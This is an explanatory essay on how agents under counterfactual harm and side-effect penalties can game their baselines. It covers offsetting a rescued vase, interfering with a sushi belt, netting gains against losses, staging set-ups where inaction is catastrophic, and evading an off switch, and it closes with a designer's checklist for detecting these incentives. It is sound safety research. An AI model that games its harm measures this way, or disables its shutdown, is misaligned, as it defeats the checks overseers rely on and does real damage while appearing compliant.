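# How an agent can game the baseline of a counterfactual harm property, and how to check for it

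## What the property compares and which baselines it can use

A counterfactual harm property requires the outcome of an artificial agent's actions to be at most a stated margin worse than the outcome under some baseline, usually the one in which the agent does nothing. Such a property is appealing because nobody has to list in advance everything the agent must not break.

A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless somebody removes it, and a robot beside the belt earns a reward for lifting it off. The robot lifts the vase, collects the reward, and sets the vase back on the belt, where it travels to the end and breaks. The vase would also have broken if the robot had never moved, so measured against inaction, the robot has done no harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built this scenario as a small simulated world in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative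 reachability* and trained agents that did exactly this. Anyone who writes or judges a harm property therefore needs to know whether an agent can satisfy it and still do the damage it was meant to prevent.

### Models, policies and verifiers

Most work on the question describes the world as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One action is the noop, which means doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues stipulate that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

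A world model is anything used to predict what would follow an action. In a toy example it is the transition function, and elsewhere it may be a learned simulator. Every baseline that involves inaction is computed with a world model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

A specification states what a policy must achieve or avoid, precisely enough to check, and a harm property is one kind of specification. A verifier takes a world model, a policy and a specification, and either proves that the policy meets the specification within that model or refutes the claim. Its verdict applies only to that model and to the specification as written. If the property compares the final state with the state that inaction would have produced, a sound verifier will correctly prove that the policy of the robot above meets it.

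### A bound or a penalty

A designer can use the comparison in two ways. A hard bound requires that expected harm stay at or below a margin $\varepsilon$, whatever the agent could earn by exceeding it. A penalty leaves every action open and subtracts a charge from the reward. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

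Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual and baseline states into a number, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of reward and deviation.

They preferred a penalty because a strict constraint rules out too much. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot cook an omelette, even if its owner wants one, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent breaks the eggs but still walks around a vase in its way, because the detour is only a small inconvenience. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, prefer a penalty for a different reason. Constrained methods presuppose that the designer can specify all the relevant constraints, which they are unwilling to assume. However, a penalty requires someone to find $\beta$, usually by trial. Krakovna, Orseau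 and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used the highest value at which the agent could still complete its task.

Penalties and bounds also give an agent different reasons to game the comparison. Suppose that doing a task in the obvious way leaves a deviation of 0.4, and that a cosmetic action would reduce the deviation to zero but lose the agent 1 unit of reward. Under a penalty with $\beta=10$, the deviation reduces the agent's reward by 4, so the agent gains a net 3 from the cosmetic action and will take it. Under a bound with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the agent already complies and gains nothing by reducing the deviation. If the bound is tightened to 0.3, the agent has to reduce the deviation to do the task. It will then take the cosmetic action even if that loses nearly all of the task's reward, as long as honest ways of meeting the bound would lose more.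 A penalty thus gives a mild incentive to game the comparison whenever there is any deviation, while a bound gives a strong incentive, but only when the agent would otherwise exceed it. Under a loose bound, the agent may also do needless damage, up to the full $\varepsilon$, if that saves it any effort.

A bound suits verification better than a penalty does, because "expected harm is at most $\varepsilon$" is either true or false of a given policy in a given model. A penalty alone does not guarantee that harm stays below any particular level, since a large enough reward can outweigh it. A designer can still train with a penalty and then check a bound on the resulting policy.

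### Two definitions of harm, each with a free parameter

The most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy is comparative: an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They describe the world by a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of random noise. Keeping the noise consistent with what actually happened and changing only the action shows what would have become of this same person, where ordinary statistics would give only an average over many. Write $a$ for the action taken, $x$ for the context, $y$ for the outcome, $U$ for the person's utility and $\bar a$ for a default action. The harm is then

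$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Counterfactual harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action. The average is over the outcomes $y^*$ that the default action might have brought, weighted by their probabilities given what in fact happened. Outcomes that would have left her worse off count as zero.

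The paper's example shows how the formula separates harm from benefit. Half of all patients with a certain disease die of it if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive (for treatment 1, 0.6 plus half of 0.4), so survival rates alone cannot distinguish them. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies under it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of patients would have recovered untreated and the treatment kills a fifth of them. It also has an expected benefit of 0.4. Without the maximum in the formula, harm and benefit would combine into a net gain of 0.3, the same as for treatment 1.

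A designer can bound the expected value of $h$ or use it as a penalty. Richens and colleagues use it as a penalty in their harm-penalised utility, $U-\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. Either way, the result depends on $\bar a$, which they leave to the practitioner to choose, like the control group in a drug trial. This choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful. For example, a doctor whose guidelines prescribe treatment 1 gives the patient nothing, and the patient dies. Measured against the default of treatment 1, the expected harm is positive (0.3, on the figures above). If a passing stranger with no duty of care also gives the patient nothing, the natural default is "no treatment". The stranger's action matches that default, so the harm is zero.

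Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put the free parameter somewhere else. In their models each outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility $d$ (a number, unrelated to the deviation measure above). An action $x$ that led to outcome $o$ harms a person under two conditions:

- H1: $u(o)<d$, so the person ended up below the default.
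- H2: there is an alternative action $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o)<u(o')$.

Strict harm adds a condition, H3, which requires $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that $x'$ would really have produced. The outcomes $o'$ and $o''$ can differ because the definition of causation used in H2 lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values while changing the action.

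This latitude is meant for cases in which a second cause would have brought about the same outcome. In one, a military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. A plain comparison with the drone doing nothing finds no difference, since the refugees die either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so H2 is true. The vase on the belt has a similar structure, with the belt in the role of the rebels. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a variant of their formula that counts only some causal paths from action to outcome. The analyst then has to choose the paths, and Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much room to tailor the result.

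The choice of default utility $d$ is also flexible. Someone who considers giving a friend golf clubs but keeps them has not harmed the friend if $d$ is the utility of having no new clubs. If the friend has been his caddy for years and has received a set before every season, $d$ is higher, and keeping the clubs is a harm. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing $d$, and they regard this flexibility as a feature.

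The result also depends on which alternative actions the model includes, and whoever writes the property decides that. In another of their cases, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver, to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car. If the model's only actions are hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed the driver, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the model also includes alerting the driver, who could have swerved clear, the same manoeuvre is strict harm.

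Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent that performs the default action does no harm, by construction. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare, terrible allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison in this case is with no treatment, which gives a positive harm. That is a fair answer for a human analyst who picks the default case by case, after the fact. But if an agent will optimise against the property, the default has to be fixed beforehand, and the agent can then look for situations where the default action is bad enough to make the agent's measured harm small.

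Richens and colleagues, in turn, object that the default-utility definition counts too much as harm and is intractable except in simple models with few variables. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally hard in general, but they expect the models that matter to be small. For an agent that acts many times in a large world, the first formula is easier to bound than the second. The other methods in the field resemble the first formula in that they compare the actual world with the world under a default course of action.

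### Three baselines on one timeline

Both definitions deal mainly with a single action and what comes of it. An agent on a conveyor line acts at every step, so the writer of the property must also decide from which moment inaction replaces what the agent really did. Let $s_t^{(k)}$ stand for the state at time $t$ if the agent follows its own policy for the first $k$ steps and does nothing after that. The usual options for the baseline state $s'_t$ are:

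- Starting-state baseline, $s'_t=s_0$: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Initial inaction baseline, $s'_t=s_t^{(0)}$: the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start.
- Stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t=s_t^{(t-1)}$: the world as it would be had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

"Doing nothing" here means taking the noop action. Another possible baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, as Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017.

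The timeline below follows an honest robot, which lifts the vase off the belt with its second action and then stands still. The vase would break at time 3 if the robot left it alone.

| Time | What happens | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vase on belt | Vase on belt | Vase on belt | (no action yet) |
| 1 | Robot walks up; vase on belt | Vase on belt | Vase on belt | Vase on belt |
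| 2 | Robot lifts vase off | Vase on belt | Vase on belt | Vase on belt |
| 3 | Robot stands still; vase safe | Vase on belt | Vase broken | Vase safe |
| 4 | Robot stands still; vase safe | Vase on belt | Vase broken | Vase safe |

Under the stepwise baseline, the rescue counts as a difference only at time 2, because the baseline includes it from then on. Under the initial inaction baseline, the difference lasts from time 2 for as long as the vase survives. A penalty that registers this difference keeps applying throughout, which gives the robot an incentive to put the vase back.

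Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that somebody has already arranged the world well. A designer who uses initial inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange it, and one who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging it in response to the agent's actions.

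A program can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, but for the initial inaction baseline it also needs to know how many steps have passed since the start (Vika, 2020, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*). The comparison then depends on more than the present state, which violates an assumption of standard training methods.

### Interference, and the move to inaction

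The starting state is the obvious baseline and the oldest in use. It works well when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues built a second toy world to show what goes wrong when there are other sources. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state. An agent whose penalty is measured against that state therefore has a reason to take the sushi away. This is called interference, where the agent stops an event it did not cause because the event would move the world away from the baseline.

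Using inaction as the baseline instead of the starting state removes the motive. The customer also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing, so the meal doesn't count as a deviation. The agent is responsible only for deviations from what happens by default, and the default may be bad. Krakovna and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that a baseline policy need not be safe or effective, and they leave open how to choose one.

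The same paper supplies an exact test for interference. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains, and ask whether the baseline policy $\pi'$ is still the best one. There is an interference incentive if some other policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better from the start, that is, if

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

where $W$ is the discounted sum of everything that the side-effect term pays. A designer can run this test on a small model before training anything.

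A side-effect term without a baseline can easily reward an agent for interfering, as a two-state example shows. The world moves irreversibly from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent acts to hold it in $x_0$. The side-effect term rewards the agent for keeping possible future goals within reach, with weight $F(0)$ on the goal of being in $x_0$ and $F(1)$ on the goal of being in $x_1$. Holding the world in $x_0$ keeps both goals available, though the second takes one extra step to reach, while letting the world move to $x_1$ keeps only the second. Holding therefore earns more reward whenever $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent will interfere unless the designer weights $x_1$ at least a hundred times as heavily as $x_0$. Krakovna and colleagues then add an initial inaction baseline, so that the agent earns the full amount for a goal if it can reach it at least as fast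 as a reference agent that began from the baseline state. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline avoids both interference and the continuing penalty for the rescued vase, but in its basic form it misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high window. One step later, the vase is in the air in the actual world and still in the agent's grip in the baseline, where the agent did nothing instead of letting go. It is intact in both. At the next step, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already falling, so it falls there too. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in both worlds, so it is never broken in one and intact in the other.

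Inaction rollouts fix this. An inaction rollout simulates the future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The property compares two of these rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state, where it is already in the air, but survives in the rollout from the baseline state, where the agent still holds it. The property therefore attributes the whole difference to the action of letting go, at the moment the agent takes it.

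Turner and colleagues use an example to show how large the error can be without this repair. An off switch will end the episode unless the agent disables it within two time steps. The penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue one auxiliary aim, staying on. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a difference of only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch at the next step. The comparison that matters is between staying on indefinitely and being off. That difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 when $\gamma$ is 0.996, the value they use in their experiments.

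The designer also chooses how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time step, which takes little computation but can miss effects that arrive after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step. Both methods place moderate demands on the world model, since it has to predict only what follows the noop in each state.

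Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can give an agent no reason to prevent damage that its earlier action set in motion. In an example from Vika, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. Krakovna and colleagues add a vase inside the house that the wind will knock over if the door stays open. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but the agent has to open it anyway. Once the door is open, the vase would also break if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door behind it. The initial inaction baseline does, because in that baseline the door was never opened and the vase is whole.

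### Measuring the deviation

Both definitions of harm need somebody's utility function. Researchers who study side effects try to do without one by measuring what has become possible or impossible for the agent, as a proxy for what people would mind losing.

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks by a discount factor for each step of the best route. Unreachability is $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the actual state $s_t$ back to the baseline state $s'_t$. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

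Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, works out a loss for every state $s$ and averages these losses over all the states. The loss for one state is

$$\max\{0,\;R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\}$$

Pushing a box into a corner, from which nobody can recover it, puts many more states out of reach than pushing it along a wall, and so costs more. Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states by a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and asks how well the agent could do on each. The average now runs over the functions $r$ in that set, and each contributes

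$$\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is the most that an agent starting from $s$ could earn if $r$ were its reward.

The first of these formulas contains a maximum with zero and the second an absolute value, but the choice is independent of the rest, and one can swap them. Truncation, the maximum with zero, counts only changes for the worse, so that an improvement costs nothing and earns no credit. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues truncates in the same way. An absolute difference charges for every change, good or bad. (Unreachability is not a difference of values and offers no such choice.)

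Turner and colleagues admit that it seems odd to penalize an agent for leaving things better than it found them, but they do so because of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to somebody switching the agent off, then evading the switch increases what the agent can achieve. An absolute measure penalizes that increase, while a truncated measure does not. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an absolute measure also penalizes improvements that people want, so the agent makes fewer of them. A designer who uses a truncated measure needs some other protection for the off switch.

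### Two routes to a low score

An agent games the baseline when it lowers the measured harm without reducing the damage the property is meant to prevent. The deviation $d(s_t;s'_t)$ depends on two states, so the agent can make it small by changing either one.

One way to game the baseline is to move the world towards it. The robot that returns the vase to the belt does this by offsetting, which means undoing or counterbalancing its own earlier effects, and the agent that takes away the sushi does it by interference. The other way is to move the baseline towards the world by changing what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent can create a set-up in which doing nothing would be catastrophic, so that almost any later damage is mild by comparison. It can restrict itself by removing its own future options, so that a penalty that depends on those options is smaller. Or it can delegate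 by starting another system on the damaging work, which then continues while the agent does nothing.

If the baseline is the starting state $s_0$ or the initial inaction state $s_t^{(0)}$, the agent can change only the actual world, not the baseline. The starting state is in the past, and within a fixed world model the initial inaction state doesn't depend on any of the agent's actions. The stepwise state $s_t^{(t-1)}$ depends on every action except the last one, so an agent that plans more than one step ahead can shape the baseline against which its next action will be measured.

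## Checking for offsetting when the baseline is fixed at the start

When the baseline is fixed at the start, the easiest way for an agent to lower its score is often to undo what it has just achieved, as the robot does when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt.

### Why the vase goes back on the belt

In Krakovna and colleagues' environment, the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, an episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. Suppose the robot takes the vase off with 17 steps left, and the penalty is 2 for every step at which the world differs from the initial inaction baseline. The robot gets the reward once, but it gets the penalty at every step for as long as the rescued vase is whole.

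A robot that stands still loses 2 at each of the 17 steps and ends with 50 − 34 = 16. A robot that puts the vase back loses 2 per step only until the vase breaks, as it does in the baseline. If it deviates from the baseline for 4 steps in total, it ends with 50 − 8 = 42.

Write $R$ for the reward, $c$ for the penalty per step, $n$ for the number of steps left and $m$ for the steps of deviation if the vase goes back. For any positive $c$,

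$$R-cm>R-cn\quad\text{whenever}\quad m<n$$

The robot gets the reward for the rescue whether or not it then puts the vase back, so a larger reward does nothing to keep the vase safe afterwards. Tuning the penalty doesn't help much either. Rescuing the vase and leaving it safe is worthwhile only while $17c<50$, which means a penalty below about 2.9. Rescuing it and then putting it back stays worthwhile until the penalty reaches 12.5. Between those two values, the only worthwhile rescue is the one that ends with a broken vase, and above 12.5 the robot doesn't rescue the vase at all. A very small penalty would work if moving reduced the robot's reward. If the return trip reduced it by 5, putting the vase back would be worthwhile only when $13c>5$, so a penalty below about 0.4 would keep the vase safe, but it would deter the robot from very little else.

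A hard bound can lead to the same choice. If the total penalty over the episode may not exceed 10, the honest rescue breaks the bound with a penalty of 34, while the rescue with a return stays within it with a penalty of 8.

### What the incentive depends on

The robot has a reason to return the vase only if several conditions hold. One is that the designer rewards an event rather than its result. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this is so common. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, although the purpose of the task is a consequence of that event, an unbroken vase. Except in simple tasks, nobody can list and reward every consequence. Those left out earn no reward, but they are penalized because they differ from the baseline. Rewarding the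 robot at every step for an unbroken vase would remove its reason to return the vase, though such a reward has difficulties of its own.

Offsetting also requires the penalty to recur, and it does when the baseline is fixed at the start, because that baseline never takes in what the agent has done since. The stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once, which *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives as a reason for choosing it. The penalty recurs under the starting-state baseline just as it does under the initial inaction baseline. This happens to do no damage in the vase world, since the vase is whole in the starting state, but a robot that earned a one-time reward for unpacking a crate would have a reason to pack it again.

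The robot must also be able to undo its work while losing less reward than the remaining penalties would take away. Finally, the deviation measure has to count the rescue as a deviation, and truncating the measure at zero can prevent this. Let the utility be 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. Once the vase in the baseline has broken, the measured harm is $\max\{0,\,0-1\}=0$ for a robot that stands still and $\max\{0,\,0-0\}=0$ for a robot that has returned its vase to the belt and let it break. Neither robot is penalized, so letting the vase break gains nothing.

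This works only with the right utility. Relative reachability truncates too, but it values being able to reach every state, including those with a broken vase. Suppose reachability shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step and the robot needs 4 steps to get the rescued vase broken. A state with a broken vase then has a reachability of about 0.96 from the actual world and 1 from the baseline, where the vase is already broken. The measure counts the difference of 0.04 as a loss at every step. Without discounting, there is no loss, because the robot can always put the vase back and so can still reach the states with a broken vase. An absolute difference penalizes the rescue with or without discounting, since it also counts the states with a whole vase that the rescue has made reachable. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with relative reachability, and those agents offset in the cases where this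 reasoning predicts it.

Truncation removes the robot's incentive to break the vase but doesn't stop it from doing so. Keeping the vase off the belt and dropping it back there both score zero, so the robot will drop it if that gains it anything, such as a free gripper.

### Netting

A truncated measure also allows another kind of offsetting, in which the agent doesn't undo the benefit it produced, and that benefit offsets damage it does elsewhere. Suppose the vase is worth 10 and a lamp on a nearby shelf is worth 8. If the robot does nothing, the vase breaks and the lamp survives, so the baseline is worth 8. The robot saves the vase but knocks over and breaks the lamp, which was in its way. The resulting world is worth 10, so the measured harm is $\max\{0,\,8-10\}=0$.

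This is netting, because the formula truncates only the total, after the gain on the vase has cancelled the loss of the lamp. The gain exceeds the loss by 2 units, so it could offset 2 more. An agent that stands to gain from destroying something therefore has a reason to look for something else to rescue.

With a baseline fixed at the start, the agent keeps this credit until the end of the episode. If the property instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step, the rescue would already be part of the baseline when the lamp fell, and the harm would be 8. Saving the vase would then offset breaking the lamp only if a single action did both.

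#### Trades between chance outcomes

Truncation stops gains in one chance outcome from offsetting losses in another, provided that the maximum is taken inside the average, as in the formula of Richens and colleagues. They describe an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market. Her return is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her new AI assistant can scale up the investment so that the return, good or bad, is 20 times as large. The expected return rises to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

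A property that compares the averages gives a harm of zero, since $\max\{0,\,100-2000\}=0$. Comparing outcome by outcome gives an expected harm of about $158, because Alice had roughly a one-in-six chance of losing money and every such loss is now 20 times as large. The gains in the other outcomes cannot reduce that figure, but they can still outweigh it in the agent's overall objective. An assistant that maximises return minus $\lambda$ times harm will scale up the investment unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.

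Comparing outcomes case by case requires random events to turn out the same way in the actual world and in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. Suppose an agent stops the person in those cases but breaks the vase itself in a different tenth of cases. The vase breaks as often as it would have without the agent, so a comparison of averages shows no harm. Matching the cases one by one shows that, in a tenth of them, the agent breaks a vase that would have survived. In a simulator, the designer can match cases by running both worlds with the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this elsewhere.

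#### Trades within one outcome

Holding chance fixed does nothing about the lamp, because the vase and the lamp belong to the same outcome. The property has to count them separately:

$$\max\{0,\,0-10\}+\max\{0,\,8-0\}=8$$

The first term covers the vase, which contributes nothing because it is better off than in the baseline. The second covers the lamp, which now counts in full.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) deal with forced organ donation by counting harm separately for each person. Five patients will each die without a different organ, and Billy is a healthy passer-by. If the surgeons kill him for his organs, five people live instead of one, so a single total for everybody shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues work out the harm to each person, using that person's current health as the default, and then add up the results. By this count, harvesting the organs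 harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

The designer still has to choose how finely to divide the count of gains and losses. If one person owns both the vase and the lamp, counting per person again lets a gain on one offset a loss on the other. Counting every object and body part separately would prevent this, but a surgeon would then count as harming the patient with each incision, no matter what the operation cured. It seems best to let a gain offset a loss only where the person who bears the loss would accept the gain as compensation.

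Adding up separate harms also ignores who suffers them. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one poor minority. The totals are equal, so an agent under a bound on total harm could inflict all the harm it is allowed on a single group. To address this, the paper adds a penalty $\alpha$ whenever the average harm in some group exceeds the population's average by more than $\beta$. Here the population's average is 0.01 and the minority's could be as high as 1, in which case any $\beta$ below 0.99 would trigger the penalty. A group can be as small as one person, which covers Billy. However, somebody has to list the groups in advance, and a harm property was appealing partly because it avoided such lists.

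### When offsetting is what people want

The agent that opens the front door to go to the store should close it before the wind knocks over the vase indoors. Closing the door undoes the agent's own earlier action, as does returning the other vase to the belt. Under an initial inaction baseline, the agent avoids a recurring penalty in both cases, even though closing the door prevents a loss and returning the vase to the belt causes one.

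A truncated measure with the right utility distinguishes the two cases. In the open-door case, the vase is whole in the baseline, so leaving the door open scores a harm of 1 and closing it reduces the harm to 0. In the conveyor belt case, the harm is 0 whatever the robot does after the rescue, so the robot has no harm to reduce. A designer without a utility function needs another way to tell the cases apart.

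Krakovna and colleagues suggest asking whether the effect that the agent undoes is part of the task's objective. Lindner and colleagues similarly consider offsetting desirable when it undoes states that are only a means to the task, and undesirable when it undoes consequences of completing it. The agent should therefore close the door that it opened to get to the store, but the robot should leave the vase unbroken, because saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues found no baseline that makes this distinction, since the existing ones allow either all offsetting or none, and in 2021 they called the problem unsolved.

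Their criterion handles these two examples well, but it doesn't account for how much time has passed. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that undoing recent effects is often welcome and otherwise tolerable, while reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that rely on them. The initial inaction baseline doesn't distinguish between the two. If an operator adds a harm property to an agent already in service, and the baseline runs from the agent's first day, the agent has a reason to reverse everything it has ever done. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan of $\tau$ steps with $\tau$ steps of inaction. The agent then benefits from offsetting only within that window, but the property misses any harm that occurs after it.

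Suppose an agent lays a footbridge across a river to carry medicine to a village. The bridge is a mere means, so the agent should remove it under Lindner and colleagues' criterion. The agent returns to do this a year later, but by then the villagers cross the bridge every day and the ferryman has gone out of business. Say that a villager's utility is 5 with the ferry, 8 with the bridge and 2 with neither. If the agent had never come, the ferry would still be running, so the baseline is 5. Leaving the bridge scores a harm of 0, and removing it scores $5-2=3$. The truncated measure is surely right to score removal as the more harmful option, even though the criterion calls for it.

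If the ferryman is still working, removing the bridge takes the villager from 8 back to 5. The harm is 0, so the property permits the removal, even though it leaves the villager worse off than with the bridge. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether anybody told the villagers that the bridge was temporary, but neither the criterion nor the measure takes this into account.

The criterion can also fail in the other direction. For example, a robot might drain a flooded cellar and leave the water in the neighbour's garden. Completing the task means putting the water somewhere, but people would still want the robot to remove it from the garden. The criterion sorts effects by their relation to the task, while the harm from undoing an effect depends on whom it now affects. The criterion is useful for a first sorting, but the designer still has to ask who would lose if the agent undid the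 effect, and who would lose if it didn't.

### Preventing one's own harm and compensating elsewhere

By closing the door, the agent prevents a harm that it would otherwise have caused, whereas the robot that saves the vase does nothing for the lamp. Moral philosophers make a related distinction about risk. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* examines an account by Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, in which a man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river. On its own, the trip would cause one expected death from cancer downstream. In one case, the man also runs an extractor that takes 100 units out of the river. In another, he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released the same amount. Barry and Cullity accept the offset in the first case but reject it in the second.

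An inaction baseline gives both cases a harm of zero. If the man had stayed at home and paid nobody, Ned would have gone boating and the river would have held the same amount of toxin. Counting harm per person makes no difference, because everyone downstream faces the same risk as in the baseline. Barry and Cullity separate the cases by adding a baseline in which neither man goes boating. Against that baseline, the man who pays Ned imposes one expected death. Berkey doubts that preventing someone else's harm is always the worse option. If an extractor was available at the same price, the man could have gone boating permissibly anyway, so he is not exploiting Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip that would otherwise be wrong.

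Another case in the same account is closer to netting. The people downstream hire the man to extract 100 units of the toxin. He extracts them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that the extraction cannot excuse the boating, because the man was already obliged to do the extraction. They therefore compare what he did with a world in which he does the job and stays ashore. The same reasoning applies to the robot that breaks the lamp, since saving the vase was its job. If the baseline has the vase safe and the lamp whole, its total is 18. The robot's world is worth 10, so the harm is 8, even without separate counts for the vase and the lamp.

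### The check

The following questions can be put to a written property before anyone trains an agent on it:

1. Does the baseline ever take in the effects of the agent's earlier actions? If not, one change can cost the agent something at every later step.
2. Does the task reward arrive once, for an event, or for as long as the result lasts?
3. Can an improvement count as a deviation? It can if the measure uses an absolute difference, or if it places value on being able to reach bad states.
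4. Does truncation apply to the average, to each chance outcome, or to each person or thing within an outcome?
5. Which effects of the task would people want the agent to undo, and who has come to rely on the others?

With a small model, a designer can also test directly for an incentive to offset by adapting the test for interference. The designer starts from the moment the agent has collected its reward, sets all further task reward to zero, and checks whether any policy does better than standing still. In the vase world, standing still incurs a penalty of 34 and returning the vase incurs a penalty of 8, so the agent has an incentive to offset.

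The open door also produces an incentive in this test, so the designer has to look at what the better policy does. The sign of unwanted offsetting is an action that lowers the measured harm but makes nobody better off. The robot's deviation drops to zero because a vase breaks, whereas the agent that closes the door lowers its score by saving a vase.

The designer needs a separate test for netting, which keeps the damage the same and varies the good deed. If the robot breaks the lamp and lets the vase fall, the baseline is worth 8, the actual world is worth 0, and the harm is 8. If it breaks the lamp and saves the vase, the harm is 0. A property allows netting if it assigns less harm to the same loss when the agent also does some unrelated good.

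A property can pass both tests and still let the robot put the vase back, because a truncated measure assigns no penalty for doing so. To rule this out, the specification must separately require that the vase be whole at the end.

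## Checking for set-ups that make inaction catastrophic

The stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to put the vase back on the belt. But because this baseline includes the agent's earlier actions, the agent can first set things up so that inaction would be catastrophic, which makes the damage it does later look mild by comparison.

### The red light and the spilled coffee

Victoria Krakovna, who was first author on the vase and sushi papers, describes a car that has to drive along a straight road and earns its reward on arrival. The car has to accelerate to set off, but then keeps its speed unless it brakes, so doing nothing keeps it moving. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the car does nothing, it runs the light and hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, it has to brake and then accelerate again.

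With inaction rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the car for the collision when it sets off, because the rollout from the moving car ends with a dead pedestrian and the rollout from the parked car doesn't. The car incurs this full penalty whether or not it later brakes. At the light, inaction would kill the pedestrian anyway, so driving on adds nothing to the penalty. Braking may add to it, since a measure that counts every change will count the pedestrian's survival as a deviation. In that case the car gets a lower total penalty by hitting the pedestrian than by stopping. The initial inaction baseline doesn't have this fault, because there the car never left and the pedestrian is alive.

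The agent that leaves the front door open is in a similar position, since the wind will break the vase unless the agent acts. In both cases, the agent isn't penalized for the damage that inaction would do. Unrelated damage can also go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would spill it too. By the same reasoning, it could ruin the upholstery or bruise a passenger.

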